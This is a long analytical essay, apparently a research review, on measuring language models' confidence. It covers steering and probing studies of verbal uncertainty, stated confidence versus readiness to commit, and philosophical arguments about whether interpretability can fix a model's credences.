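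It is also unclear what the direction represents. The high-doubt questions were presumably harder for the model, so the subtraction may have captured unfamiliarity with the question as well as a tendency to hedge. When the researchers added the direction to answers they had flagged as likely errors, Llama 3.1 8B's refusals on NQ-Open rose from 9% to 20%, so "unwillingness to answer" describes the direction about as well as "verbal uncertainty" does. The effect was specific to this direction, because random vectors of the same size barely changed the doubt in wrong answers.

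### Hedges, refusals and numbers

*Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (Mazzaccara, Bertolazzi and Bernardi, 2026) compared three ways of expressing uncertainty in one small model, Qwen3-4B. It reused the stories about objects hidden in boxes, in which the text either settles where the object is or leaves more than one box open. When the location was open, the model should have used a word such as "might", replied "I don't know", or given a confidence below 5 on a scale from 1 to 5, depending on the method. The model wrongly expressed certainty in 14% of these cases when tested on words such as "might", 27% when tested on replying "I don't know", and 80% when tested on the numerical scale.

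The last figure may exaggerate the problem. The prompt asked how confident the model was about the answer to a yes-or-no question, but the model had not yet given an answer. If it was sure that the object *might* be in the blue box, writing 5 would have been reasonable.

The researchers then analysed the network with a transcoder, a tool that represents a layer's computation as many features, few of which are active at once. They found 20 features that were more active in the uncertain stories and that pushed the model towards "might" or "could". Multiplying the activity of these features by 2.5 corrected 32 of the 34 errors with words. Suppressing them cut the model's correct expressions of uncertainty from 99% to zero. The researchers found no equivalent for certainty, since suppressing the 20 features most associated with certain answers left the model as certain as before.

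This model therefore seems to assert things plainly by default and to hedge only when something specific triggers it. If other models work the same way, an unhedged sentence is weak evidence of high credence, because the trigger may not have been strong enough to produce a hedge.

Tripling the activity of the same 20 features changed 30 of the 82 answers to which the model had wrongly committed into "I don't know", but it corrected only 1 of 241 errors in the model's numerical statements of confidence. In those 241 cases the model already gave "5" an average probability of 0.95, which left little room for change. So hedges and refusals share a cause in this network, but that cause has little effect on its numbers.

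This doesn't settle whether the features represent the open possibilities or a tendency to be cautious. The researchers found the features using stories the model got right, and in those stories the evidence and the choice of word always changed together. In the stories it got wrong, the features were too weak, but the model may either have failed to represent the second open box or represented it without reflecting it in its answer.

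### Where the model stores its confidence

A model could work out its confidence when someone asks for it, or it could assess an answer while processing it and retrieve that assessment later. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, tested these possibilities, mainly on Google's Gemma 3 27B, which has 62 layers. Their prompt contained a quiz question, the model's earlier answer, a line break, an instruction to choose one of ten confidence labels, from "No chance" to "Almost certain", and a final colon.

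The line break matters because each token's activations depend only on the text up to that point. At the line break the network has processed the question and the answer but not the request for a rating. If the activations there control the rating, the model must have begun to assess the answer before the request. The researchers intervened in several ways:

- **Steering.** They subtracted the average activations for the 25 least confident answers from those for the 25 most confident, using only correct answers. Adding the difference at the line break raised the model's stated confidence, and subtracting it lowered it. The effect peaked in layers 21 to 25. At the final colon it peaked later, in layers 30 to 35, and at the token just after the line break there was no effect.
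- **Patching.** They replaced the answer's tokens with an average over other answers, which sent the stated confidence to the lowest label. Restoring the original activations at the line break, in a single layer, brought back part of the original confidence.
- **Swapping.** They copied the activations at the line break from one question to another. Confident answers got lower ratings when they received activations from unconfident ones, and the reverse swap raised ratings. Swaps between answers with similar confidence served as a control for the disruption that any swap causes.
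- **Attention blocking.** Attention is the mechanism by which each token takes in information from earlier ones, and researchers can cut individual links. With a short prompt that asked for a digit from 0 to 9, cutting the link from the colon to the line break changed about 21% of the ratings. Cutting the link from the line break to the answer changed about 20%, with the effect in earlier layers. Cutting the colon's own links to the question and answer changed about 10%, no more than a control did.

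These results suggest that information passes from the answer to the line break and from there to the colon. The swaps are the most convincing evidence, because the recipient's question and answer stayed the same while its rating moved towards the donor's.

The blocking experiment is weaker evidence. Each cut left most ratings unchanged, and with the longer prompt, cutting the link from the colon to the line break had no effect. Kumaran and colleagues suggest that the information then travels through the hundred or more tokens of instructions in between. But those tokens come after the request and could draw information directly from the question and answer, so cutting only the colon's links doesn't rule out that the model makes a fresh assessment when asked. The researchers call stored confidence the dominant route and accept that there may be others.

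They also describe the assessment as automatic, but the design only partly supports this. The prompt opened by telling the model that it would see an answer it had given before, which may be enough to make it re-examine the answer.

The pattern also appeared in Qwen 2.5 7B and, with some differences, in the reasoning model Magistral Small. In Magistral, erasing the information at the line break didn't disrupt the ratings, possibly because the reasoning text before the answer contained the same information.

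### More than token probabilities

Stated confidence depends on more than the probabilities the network gave to the answer's own tokens, though a summary of these would be the simplest thing for it to store. Kumaran and colleagues found that six summaries of the logarithms of these probabilities (log-probabilities), including the average and the minimum, together explained 10% of the variation in Gemma's stated confidence. The activations at the line break explained a further 38%. Interventions at the token just before the answer, where the network selects the answer's first token, had no effect on the ratings.

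The researchers conclude that the model makes a richer evaluation of how well the answer fits the question. Their data are better evidence that stated confidence contains extra information than that this information concerns the quality of the answer. The average log-probability separated right answers from wrong ones with a score of 0.75, where 0.5 is chance, and stated confidence scored 0.71. If the extra information were mainly about the quality of the answer, we might expect stated confidence to have the higher score. The additional 38% could reflect anything that affects which label the model picks, including a tendency to pick cautious labels on some subjects.

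Token probabilities are also an inconsistent measure because the probability of an answer depends on the text before it, as Kim and Kang (2026) point out in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*. A different prompt could therefore change how much of the stated confidence these probabilities explain.

### Confidence and the decision to commit

*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, a follow-up by Kumaran alone, investigates what the extra information is about. Four models each answered two sets of multiple-choice questions without reasoning, which gave eight combinations of model and question set. The models rated their confidence in each answer. In a new prompt, they saw the question and their answer again and chose between showing the answer to a user and replying "I don't know".

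Kumaran calculated how well each measure of confidence separated right answers from wrong ones, and how well it separated answers the model committed to from those it withheld. When the models used verbal labels, their stated confidence scored only 0.53 to 0.65 on right and wrong answers. It scored 0.05 to 0.26 higher at predicting whether the model would commit to an answer, with a median difference of 0.13. Token probabilities, rescaled to improve their calibration, scored 0.62 to 0.80 on right and wrong answers and predicted commitment about equally well, with a median difference of 0.02.

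Four reasoning models showed the same tendency. The difference for stated confidence was positive in 15 of 16 combinations, with a median of 0.16.

A difference of this size is compatible with a perfectly sincere report of credence. Suppose a model's credences are calibrated and spread evenly between 0 and 1, and it reports them exactly and commits to an answer whenever its credence is above 0.5. Its reports then predict its decisions perfectly, with a score of 1. Their score for separating right answers from wrong ones is

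$$\int_0^1 2c\,(2c - c^2)\,dc = \frac{5}{6} \approx 0.83.$$

Here $2c$ is the density of credences among the right answers, and $2c - c^2$ is the share of wrong answers with a credence below $c$. The score falls 0.17 short of 1 because some answers with a credence of 0.8 are wrong. This shortfall is slightly larger than the medians in the experiment, even though this model's confidence is purely an estimate of correctness.

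The abstention study recognises this problem and adds a second analysis. It removes the part of stated confidence that token probabilities can predict, then tests what the remainder predicts. It also does the reverse. The table gives median scores for the models that answered without reasoning:

| What remains | Right or wrong | Commit or abstain |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence, without the part shared with token probabilities | 0.49 | 0.64 |
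| Token probabilities, without the part shared with stated confidence | 0.69 | 0.63 |

The remainder of stated confidence has no general relation to whether the answer is right, but it still helps predict whether the model will stand by it. Kumaran concludes that stated confidence reflects "commit-readiness", a disposition to stand behind an answer. However, the two scores in the last column are almost the same, and the study found no reliable difference between them. Token probabilities also carry information of their own about commitment and, unlike stated confidence, keep their information about correctness.

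Mistaken beliefs would produce the same pattern. Imagine a model with a credence of 0.9 in a common misconception. It would report high confidence, commit to the answer and be wrong. If its token probabilities didn't share the error, the remainder of its stated confidence would predict the decision and not the truth. Kumaran's preferred account treats stated confidence as

$$z_T + z_D,$$

where $z_T$ tracks correctness and $z_D$ is unrelated to it but affects the decision. Nothing in the data prevents $z_D$ from being a persistent error in the model's credences instead of a separate readiness to commit. Kumaran accepts that a subjective estimate can count as confidence without being well calibrated.

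The procedure may also have made the ratings correlate with the decisions. The prompts for both showed the model "your previous answer", while the token probabilities came from when it first answered. Seeing an answer again could make the model more or less confident in it, which would affect the rating and the decision but not the token probabilities.

Gemma 4 31B's decision whether to abstain was largely settled before any text about abstaining appeared. At the token just after the answer, a probe of the model's activations predicted the later decision with a score of 0.94. A second probe predicted correctness with a score of only 0.66. The model's stated confidence and token probabilities together predicted the decision with a score of about 0.82, so the activations held information about the decision that these measures did not capture.

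Kumaran also steered the model while it was deciding, using a direction for stated confidence from which he had removed any overlap with the direction for token probabilities. Pushing towards low confidence made the model withhold more answers. Pushing towards high confidence had a smaller effect, perhaps because the model withheld only about 15% of its answers to begin with. Steering with the part of the token-probability direction that didn't overlap with stated confidence also changed the model's decisions.

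In both studies, a state that forms just after the answer influences the confidence the model later reports, and token probabilities only partly account for that state. The studies describe it differently, one as an evaluation of the answer and the other as a readiness to commit to it. Some of this difference may come from the type of question used. Gemma 3's labels separated right answers from wrong ones with a score of 0.71 on short-answer quiz questions and 0.56 on questions with four options. The earlier study also did not test whether the information beyond token probabilities predicted correctness, so the later result challenges its interpretation but not its measurements.

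### Are the two signals separate?

Several researchers describe the direction for stated confidence as almost at right angles to the direction for accuracy, which suggests that the network represents the two separately. The usual measure is cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions, 0 for directions at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. The first three rows below come from *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* and the others from the abstention study.

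| Directions compared | Model | How the researchers found them | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy and stated confidence | Qwen2.5-7B | Probe weights | Below 0.04 |
| The same, when the model only rates its confidence | Qwen2.5-7B | Differences between averages | Up to 0.26 |
| The same, when it answers and rates together | Qwen2.5-7B | Differences between averages | As low as −0.63 |
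| Correctness and the decision to commit | Gemma 4 31B | Probe weights | −0.01 |
| Token probability and stated confidence | Gemma 4 31B | Differences between averages | 0.35 to 0.48 |
| The same | Gemma 3 27B | Differences between averages | About 0.80 |

The values near zero all come from probe weights, and two signals can be correlated even when their probes' weights are at right angles. Suppose two numbers in the activations have a correlation of 0.8, and one probe reads only the first while the other reads only the second. The probes' weights are at right angles, but their readings have a correlation of 0.8. The two probes in the first row also learned from different prompts, one asking for an answer and the other for a confidence rating. Poulis and colleagues found that changing the prompt but not the facts could turn a truth direction by almost a right angle.

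A better reason to think the signals differ is that a probe can find information that the reports don't reflect. In Qwen2.5-7B, the reading along the accuracy direction correlated at 0.80 with how often the model answered a question correctly, even when the prompt never mentioned confidence. The negative value in the third row suggests that how an evaluator asks also matters. When the model solved a problem and rated its confidence in the same response, the activations associated with high stated confidence tended to be those associated with wrong answers. The near match in Gemma 3, however, is evidence against a general rule that expression and uncertainty occupy separate parts of a network.

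### Why steering does not identify a belief

A model's report of its confidence depends on several states at once, and changing any of them changes the report. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* derives steering vectors by comparing activations for the same question under 11 prompts that told the model to express different levels of confidence. Because the question and the evidence stayed the same, the vectors mainly capture a requested manner of speaking. Steering with such a vector at different strengths still moved Llama 3.1 8B's average stated confidence on mathematics problems from 18% to 86%.

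Kumaran and colleagues' vector came from spontaneous differences in confidence between answers, and Ji and colleagues' came from questions that produced more or less hedging. All three vectors change what the model reports, but that effect alone gives an evaluator no reason to conclude that one represents a degree of belief and another a tone of voice.

The same difficulty affects claims to have found the source of overconfidence. In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) studied questions that two models with 3 billion weights had answered wrongly. They replaced each wrong answer with the right one and selected the cases where the model's confidence then fell sharply. The ten components most responsible for the difference were mainly in the middle and later layers. Steering these components reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 0.49 to 0.11 in one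 model and from 0.57 to 0.02 in the other.

Zhao and colleagues say the components inflate the model's stated confidence. But the components may instead carry the mistaken belief itself, because a model that believes its wrong answer should be less confident when it sees a different one. The better calibration is not enough to tell which explanation is right, since a model that is usually wrong can achieve it by giving every answer a similar low number. The researchers state clearly that they measure the model's stated confidence, not its uncertainty.

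Asking about rival answers would be a more direct test. If steering raises a model's credence that Australia's capital is Canberra, its credence in Sydney has to fall. If steering only makes the model sound surer, its stated confidence should rise for whichever answer the evaluator asks about. Models already show signs of the second pattern without steering. *Read Your Own Mind* (2025) cites evidence that a model may give one answer with 100% confidence and a different answer with 95% on another attempt. It adds that there is no scientific consensus on what stated confidence represents.

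### Self-assessment, commitment or style

The evidence best fits a mixed explanation, in which the network assesses its answer after producing it, this assessment influences both the confidence it states and whether it commits to the answer, and training largely determines how high its stated confidence usually is.

Learned style explains a model's usual level of stated confidence well. When Gemma 4 gave its confidence as a number on one set of difficult questions, it wrote "100" over 98% of the time, although only about 60% of those answers were right. Its verbal labels on the same set still separated right answers from wrong ones with a score of 0.64, so the model had some relevant information that its habit of writing "100" concealed. Similarly, Qwen3-4B's numbers did not respond to the features behind its hedges.

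The chat version of Llama 3.1 8B also reported an average confidence of about 88% without steering, while the base version's averages were all 52% or lower. A steering direction taken from the base version could move the chat version's average from 11% to 96%, so post-training seems to have raised the default level without creating the direction. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) argues that a model's habitual numbers can be so concentrated that later reinforcement learning has little chance to explore others, and proposes changing the habit first with supervised training. But a general habit can't explain the swaps, in which moving activations from one particular answer to another also moved the rating.

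Self-assessment explains why reports differ between answers and why the relevant state forms only after the answer. There is less evidence that it explains everything in the reports. In the models that answered without reasoning, stated confidence typically accounted for only about 2% of the explained variation in correctness that token probabilities did not also account for. The case is stronger for reasoning models. Their stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones better than token probabilities did in four of seven comparisons, although token probabilities are a poor measure of uncertainty once a model has finished a long chain of reasoning.

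**Readiness to commit** explains why reports predict decisions, and it fits two other results. The features that led Qwen3-4B to write "might" also led it to write "I don't know", and the direction that made Llama's answers more doubtful also made it refuse more often. This explanation is compatible with one based on credence, because if a model commits to an answer whenever it is sure enough, its readiness rises and falls with its credence.

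Changing the stakes can help distinguish a model's credence from its readiness to commit to an answer. On one set of questions, GPT-4o withheld 72% of its answers when the prompt urged caution and 35% when it didn't. The models had rated their confidence before they saw either prompt, so the experiment can't show whether the warning would have changed the ratings too. The warning also told the model that some questions had no correct option, which is a good reason to be less sure of an answer whatever the stakes. An evaluator could instead announce a penalty for wrong answers, with no information about the questions, and then ask for a confidence rating. The rating should fall if it expresses readiness to commit, but not if it expresses credence.

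## What remains undetermined when behaviour and mechanism are known

Suppose an evaluator could run every test described so far without error. She would know every answer the model would give, every bet it would take and every activation involved. Two accounts of the model's beliefs could still fit everything she knew, as they could for Lewis's imaginary interpreter of Karl. How much this matters depends on how different the accounts are and what she wants to use them for.

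### Trading belief against value

An expected utility is a sum of probabilities multiplied by utilities, so an evaluator can raise one and lower the other without changing her predictions. For each possible state of the world $s$, she picks any positive number $k(s)$. She multiplies every utility in that state by $k(s)$, divides the state's probability by $k(s)$, and rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. If the original probabilities and utilities are $p$ and $u$, the new expected utility of an act $a$ is

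$$\sum_s \frac{p(s)}{k(s)\,Z}\,k(s)\,u(a,s) = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_s p(s)\,u(a,s), \qquad Z = \sum_s \frac{p(s)}{k(s)}.$$

The factors $k(s)$ cancel. Every act's expected utility is divided by the same number $Z$, so the ranking of the acts stays the same.

Suppose a model has to give advice about a drug that is either safe or harmful. On one reading, its credence is 0.6 that the drug is safe and 0.4 that it is harmful. The evaluator gets a rival reading by dividing each credence by $k$, which is set at 1 for "safe" and 6 for "harmful". The results are 0.6 and 0.067, which rescale to 0.9 and 0.1.

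| Advice | Utility if safe (both readings) | Utility if harmful (0.6 reading) | Expected utility (0.6 reading) | Utility if harmful (0.9 reading) | Expected utility (0.9 reading) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full dose | 10 | −12 | 1.2 | −72 | 1.8 |
| Half dose | 5 | −3 | 1.8 | −18 | 2.7 |
| No drug | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Either the model is unsure about the drug and moderately averse to harm, or it is fairly confident (the 0.9 reading) and six times as averse. Both readings predict that it will prefer a half dose to a full dose, and a full dose to none. If the evaluator also divides all the utilities on the 0.9 reading by 1.5, the expected utilities match exactly, so both readings predict the same frequency for each option even if the model chooses partly at random.

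Coherence tests don't help, because both sets of credences obey the laws of probability. New evidence doesn't help either. If a trial result is twice as likely when the drug is safe, the odds of safety rise from 1.5 to 3 on one reading and from 9 to 18 on the other, and the predicted advice is still the same on both. The diagnosis tests described above allow a difference in credences to be offset by a difference in values, because they let the value of an action depend on whether the patient is ill.

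Leonard Savage's theorem, the best-known derivation of probabilities from preferences, avoids the problem by assuming that an outcome is worth the same in every state. Inferring a model's beliefs from bets for points requires the same assumption. It is reasonable for bets about coloured balls in an urn, but less so for bets about patients, since a model trained to avoid harm might give any loss more weight when a patient is in danger.

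The model's reports can provide information that its choices don't. Suppose it writes "60%" both for drawing a red ball from an urn in which 60 of the 100 balls are red and for the drug. If it uses the same convention for both, its credence about the drug is 0.6.

Kumaran's proposal that stated confidence reflects a readiness to stand behind an answer could support the reading that the model is 0.9 sure the drug is safe. The model might write "60%" because it is reluctant to endorse something that could hurt a patient. An evaluator could test this by asking about the same drug in a setting where nobody will take it. If the report rose to "90%", the 0.9 reading would be more plausible, provided the new setting gave the model no evidence about the drug.

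### Degrees of belief that are not probabilities

A more radical alternative is to give up the laws of probability. In decision theory, representation theorems show that anyone whose preferences meet certain conditions can be described as maximising expected utility with some set of probabilities. Zynda (2000) points out in *Representation Theorems and Realism About Degrees of Belief* that the same preferences also fit degrees of belief that break the laws of probability, unless we assume the expected utility framework.

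For example, a model might have credences of 0.6 and 0.4 and weight each utility by its credence. Squaring the credences gives degrees of belief of 0.36 and 0.16, which add up to only 0.52. If the model instead weights each utility by the square root of its degree of belief, the weights are still 0.6 and 0.4, so it makes exactly the same choices. An evaluator can infer only the combination of beliefs and decision rule from those choices, and has to assume one to find the other.

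Meacham and Weisberg (2011) conclude that representation theorems can't tell us what degrees of belief are, and that decision theory needs firmer foundations. This removes the puzzle about preferences but leaves evaluators without a definition of degrees of belief. *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory* instead examines when two such descriptions are different ways of saying the same thing, and develops a "structural" form of realism about credences.

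In the example with squares, the two descriptions do not seem to differ in substance. The squares are an inconvenient notation for an ordinary set of credences. Anyone who knows the rule can convert 0.36 into 0.6, and the model accepts the same odds under both descriptions.

### Does the comparison with temperature hold?

Davidson compared rival interpretations to temperature scales to illustrate this harmless kind of indeterminacy. The comparison fits Zynda's argument, at least in this simple case, because changing the numbers and the decision rule together is like converting Celsius to Fahrenheit.

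Trading belief against value is unlike converting a temperature between scales, because it can change what someone should do. People often want to use a model's beliefs without its preferences. Suppose a doctor asks the model about a drug and applies her own utilities, 10 for a full dose if the drug is safe and −30 if it is harmful. If one reading of the model gives it a credence of 0.6 that the drug is safe, the expected utility of prescribing is −6. If another gives it a credence of 0.9, the expected utility is +6. Both readings fit everything the model would do, but the doctor should act differently depending on which is right, if she trusts the model's judgment.

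The disagreement is tolerable if it is small. If the evaluator had good reason to think that the model weights the harmful state between 0.8 and 1.25 times as heavily as her first reading assumes, the model's credence would lie between about 0.55 and 0.65. A difference of that size would change few decisions. The size of the remaining indeterminacy therefore depends on how tightly she can bound the model's values, and for a medical question the bounds may be loose.

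### Several explanations of one small network

If behaviour fits two readings, the obvious next step is to look inside the network to see which is right. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the usual standards for explaining how a network works pick out a single explanation, using networks small enough to search almost exhaustively.

In their main example, a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each learned XOR, a function of two inputs that outputs 1 when exactly one of them is 1. There are several ways to compute it. One is to check that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1. Another is to check for "the first but not the second" and for "the second but not the first", then see whether either holds. The researchers looked for the network's method from two directions:

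- **From the network to the algorithm.** They tried every circuit, a subset of the neurons and connections, and kept those that computed XOR perfectly on their own. There were 85. They then looked for ways to interpret each neuron as a logic gate, and found an average of about 536 consistent interpretations per circuit.
- **From the algorithm to the network.** They took two candidate algorithms and searched for groups of neurons that matched the algorithms' intermediate steps. In a perfect match, changing a step in the algorithm and changing the matching neurons always have the same effect on the output. They found 159 perfect matches, with at least one for each algorithm.

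Across their wider set of networks, fewer than 2% had exactly one match of the second type, and none had exactly one interpreted circuit. The median number of interpreted circuits grew from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, but the number fell when a network had to learn several functions at once, up to four. A language model is far larger than these networks and learns far more functions, so it is unclear which effect would be stronger.

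Different circuits can perform the same computation. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues extracted 75 circuits from five language models with 70 million to 1.4 billion weights, using a task in which the model copies a token from earlier in the text. The circuits varied with how common the tokens were, but a circuit found with rare tokens also worked on common ones. In all but the smallest model, the connections shared by most of the circuits were enough for at least 99% of the performance. However, *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) reports that its circuits were not interchangeable, so evaluators have to check each case.

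Preferring the simplest explanation won't always leave only one either. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives an example in which a symmetry of the model swaps two minimal explanations. Any preference that respects the symmetry must rate them equally.

Rival circuits are often a minor problem for an evaluator interested in credence. She mainly wants to know whether a single internal state drives both the model's words and its bets, and many circuits could be alike in this respect but differ in the route. Labels are a bigger problem. Méloux and colleagues treated two interpretations as the same if they differed only by swapping 0 and 1, which is sensible for logic gates. But if 1 stands for "true", the swap turns belief into disbelief, as it did for the probes trained without labels. Similarly, an evaluator could label a state that makes the model write "60%" as 0.6 or 0.9.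 Every intervention on the state would have the same result under either label, because the label plays no part in the model's computation.

### Any algorithm in any network

With enough freedom in how to match an algorithm to a network, the matching becomes trivial. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that any algorithm for a task can be matched perfectly to any network that performs it, under these conditions:

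- the possible inputs can be listed, as strings of text can;
- no layer loses information about the input;
- every layer has some state that would produce each possible output;
- the network has enough room, in the right order, for the algorithm's steps.

Researchers usually allow only linear matches, which amount to rotating the activations before reading variables off them, but the proof allows any reversible transformation, however complicated.

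The experiments show that this also happens in practice. In one task, a sentence introduces two people, one of whom gives something to the other, and the model has to name the recipient. Sutter and colleagues looked for a match between the model and an algorithm that identifies the order of the names. To test the match, they transplanted parts of the network's state from one sentence to another and checked whether the answer changed as the algorithm predicted. With flexible transformations, the predictions were 100% right even for untrained language models with random weights, because the transformation had in effect learned the task itself.

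In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) recognise an old philosophical problem in this result. In the 1980s and 1990s, Hilary Putnam and John Searle argued that, on a loose enough definition, almost any physical object carries out any computation. Other philosophers replied that the object must also have the right causes and effects. Sutter and colleagues' matches meet that requirement but are still too easy to find.

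Geiger and colleagues accept that such a match counts as implementing the algorithm, but deny that it explains much. In their example, a child learns to judge whether two shapes are the same and whether two faces are the same, then whether the two pairs are alike in this respect. If she works it out in those steps, she should also be able to do the same task with arrows that point up or down. An explanation is good if it predicts behaviour in cases that were not used to construct it. The matches in the naming task did badly by this standard, since they failed when the test sentences used names that had not appeared in training.

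Suppose one algorithm computes a credence of 0.6 in the drug's safety and reports it as "60%", while another computes 0.9 and understates it as "60%". If both produce the same answers as the network, the theorem provides a match between the network and each algorithm. No experiment on those answers could refute either match, so the philosophical argument applies in full. Limiting the transformations and requiring each match to predict new cases turns most of this into a practical problem that better experiments can reduce. For example, a match fitted to questions about drugs should also predict the model's bets on historical dates. But the limits assume that the network works in a reasonably simple way, which is itself a form of charity, and they don't remove the freedom to relabel a state.

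### What would make one reading correct?

Interpretationists hold that a system has whatever beliefs belong to the best overall explanation of its behaviour as rational. Wilder, who has supervised research on whether models act on the probabilities they state, takes a view of this kind and thinks it is useful to attribute beliefs to a system if they let us predict what it will do next. On his view, systems range from those with no beliefs at all, whose response to one situation doesn't help us predict their response to another, to perfect maximisers of expected utility. He places strong models fairly near the perfect maximisers, at least on simple decisions, and recommends Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman's *What Does ChatGPT Want? An Interpretationist Guide* for the philosophical background.

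Wilder also sees no way to avoid a standard of rationality, because sufficiently bizarre beliefs and preferences can explain any behaviour. Interpretationists can apply such a standard to the drug example. If nothing suggests that the model weights harm six times as heavily as usual, the 0.6 reading makes better sense of the model. But developers train models to be cautious about medicine, so the heavier weight may be reasonable. If the two readings then explain the model equally well, an interpretationist should say there is no further fact about which credence it has.

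Representationalists think there may be such a fact, because they take a belief to be an internal state with the right role. Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, review five conditions for representing the world and argue that language models satisfy them all. An internal state must carry information about the world, affect what the system does, take part in recognisable reasoning, share the structure of what it represents, and result from a selective process such as training. Their main example is a small model trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello. Probes could recover the state of each square of the board from the model's activations with an error rate of 1.7%.

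They are less sure that models have beliefs and desires, which on nearly every theory also require stable dispositions to act. So representationalists need evidence from behaviour as well. Their approach can still rule out some interpretations that fit the behaviour, such as one that attributes two separate credences where the network has a single state. It is less clear how they could use it to choose between credences of 0.6 and 0.9, since all five conditions concern what a state represents, not how strongly the model believes it.

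Chalmers proposes thought logging as an ambitious test of such theories. A second system would take the full computational facts about a model, with any relevant facts about its surroundings, and produce a running list of its beliefs, goals and probabilities. An entry for a chess program might record a goal of winning and a credence of 0.8 that a certain queen move would achieve it. This adapts Lewis's version of interpretation to AI systems. Chalmers expects the project to take decades. Current probes must be trained separately for each claim, and the methods that find millions of features at once mostly find concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, rather than complete claims.

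The second system needs a theory of what gives a state its content before it can write "0.8" in the log. Chalmers thinks such theories mainly appeal to information (what the state correlates with) and use (what the state causes). These can imply different credences. If a state occurs with claims that are true 60% of the time, but the model bets as though they were 85% likely, the credence is 0.6 going by information and 0.85 going by use. Use seems the better guide here, because a theory based on information alone would, like VOCAL, never find a model overconfident.

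Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, object that methods like probing are too coarse to identify beliefs. They use Michael Bratman's distinction between believing a claim and accepting it, or treating it as good enough to act on. A builder may accept that a beam will crack, and plan for it, while believing it probably won't. Acceptance can influence behaviour, cohere with other attitudes and appear across many subjects, so a state could largely meet Herrmann and Levinstein's four standards without being a belief. To tell the two apart, Friedman and Duede would vary the evidence and the practical stakes separately, because belief should respond to evidence, while acceptance also responds to stakes.

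This is a strong argument against relying on probes alone, but a weaker one against combining them with behavioural evidence, an approach Friedman and Duede favour. For example, an evaluator could add a probe to the penalty test suggested above for stated confidence and check whether the probe's reading also changes with the penalty.

### Who holds the credence?

All these positions assume that the evaluator knows whose belief she is looking for. Wilder asks whether it belongs to the base model, the model with particular instructions, or the model with a whole conversation in its context. If different characters give different answers, the model could be a platform that simulates several believers or a single believer underlying all the characters.

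Whether an evaluator counts a network's characters as one believer or several can decide whether a model passes a coherence test. Suppose the assistant gives a credence of 0.85 that a drug is safe, and a nervous pharmacist played by the same network gives 0.6 that it isn't. These credences in a claim and its denial add up to 1.45, which is incoherent for one believer but only a disagreement between two. An evaluator who treats every conversation as a new believer can explain away any inconsistency between conversations, but then can't use a credence measured in one conversation as evidence about the next.

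Different mental states may belong to different candidates. Chalmers distinguishes standing beliefs, which a network would store in its weights, from active judgments, which would appear in its activations. On that view, the network could store the information about the drug while the assistant or the pharmacist makes the judgment. Similarly, Goldstein and Levinstein ask about representation mainly in the language model and about action mainly in the chatbot built on it.

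Friedman and Duede mention a theory that falls between one believer and many, on which a single mind can be fragmented, with different beliefs guiding it in different contexts. Chalmers similarly suggests that models whose verdicts on a question depend on the prompt may have no stable belief about it, only beliefs relative to a context.

An evaluator could narrow this down by training the network on new evidence about the drug, presented only in the assistant's conversations, and then questioning the pharmacist. If both credences rise, the two characters draw on the same stored information, and the gap between their credences probably comes from how each one judges or reports it. The result may depend on how developers create a character. In the role-playing experiments described above, Llama's lightly trained characters seemed to rely more on the network's modern knowledge than its thoroughly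 trained ones did.
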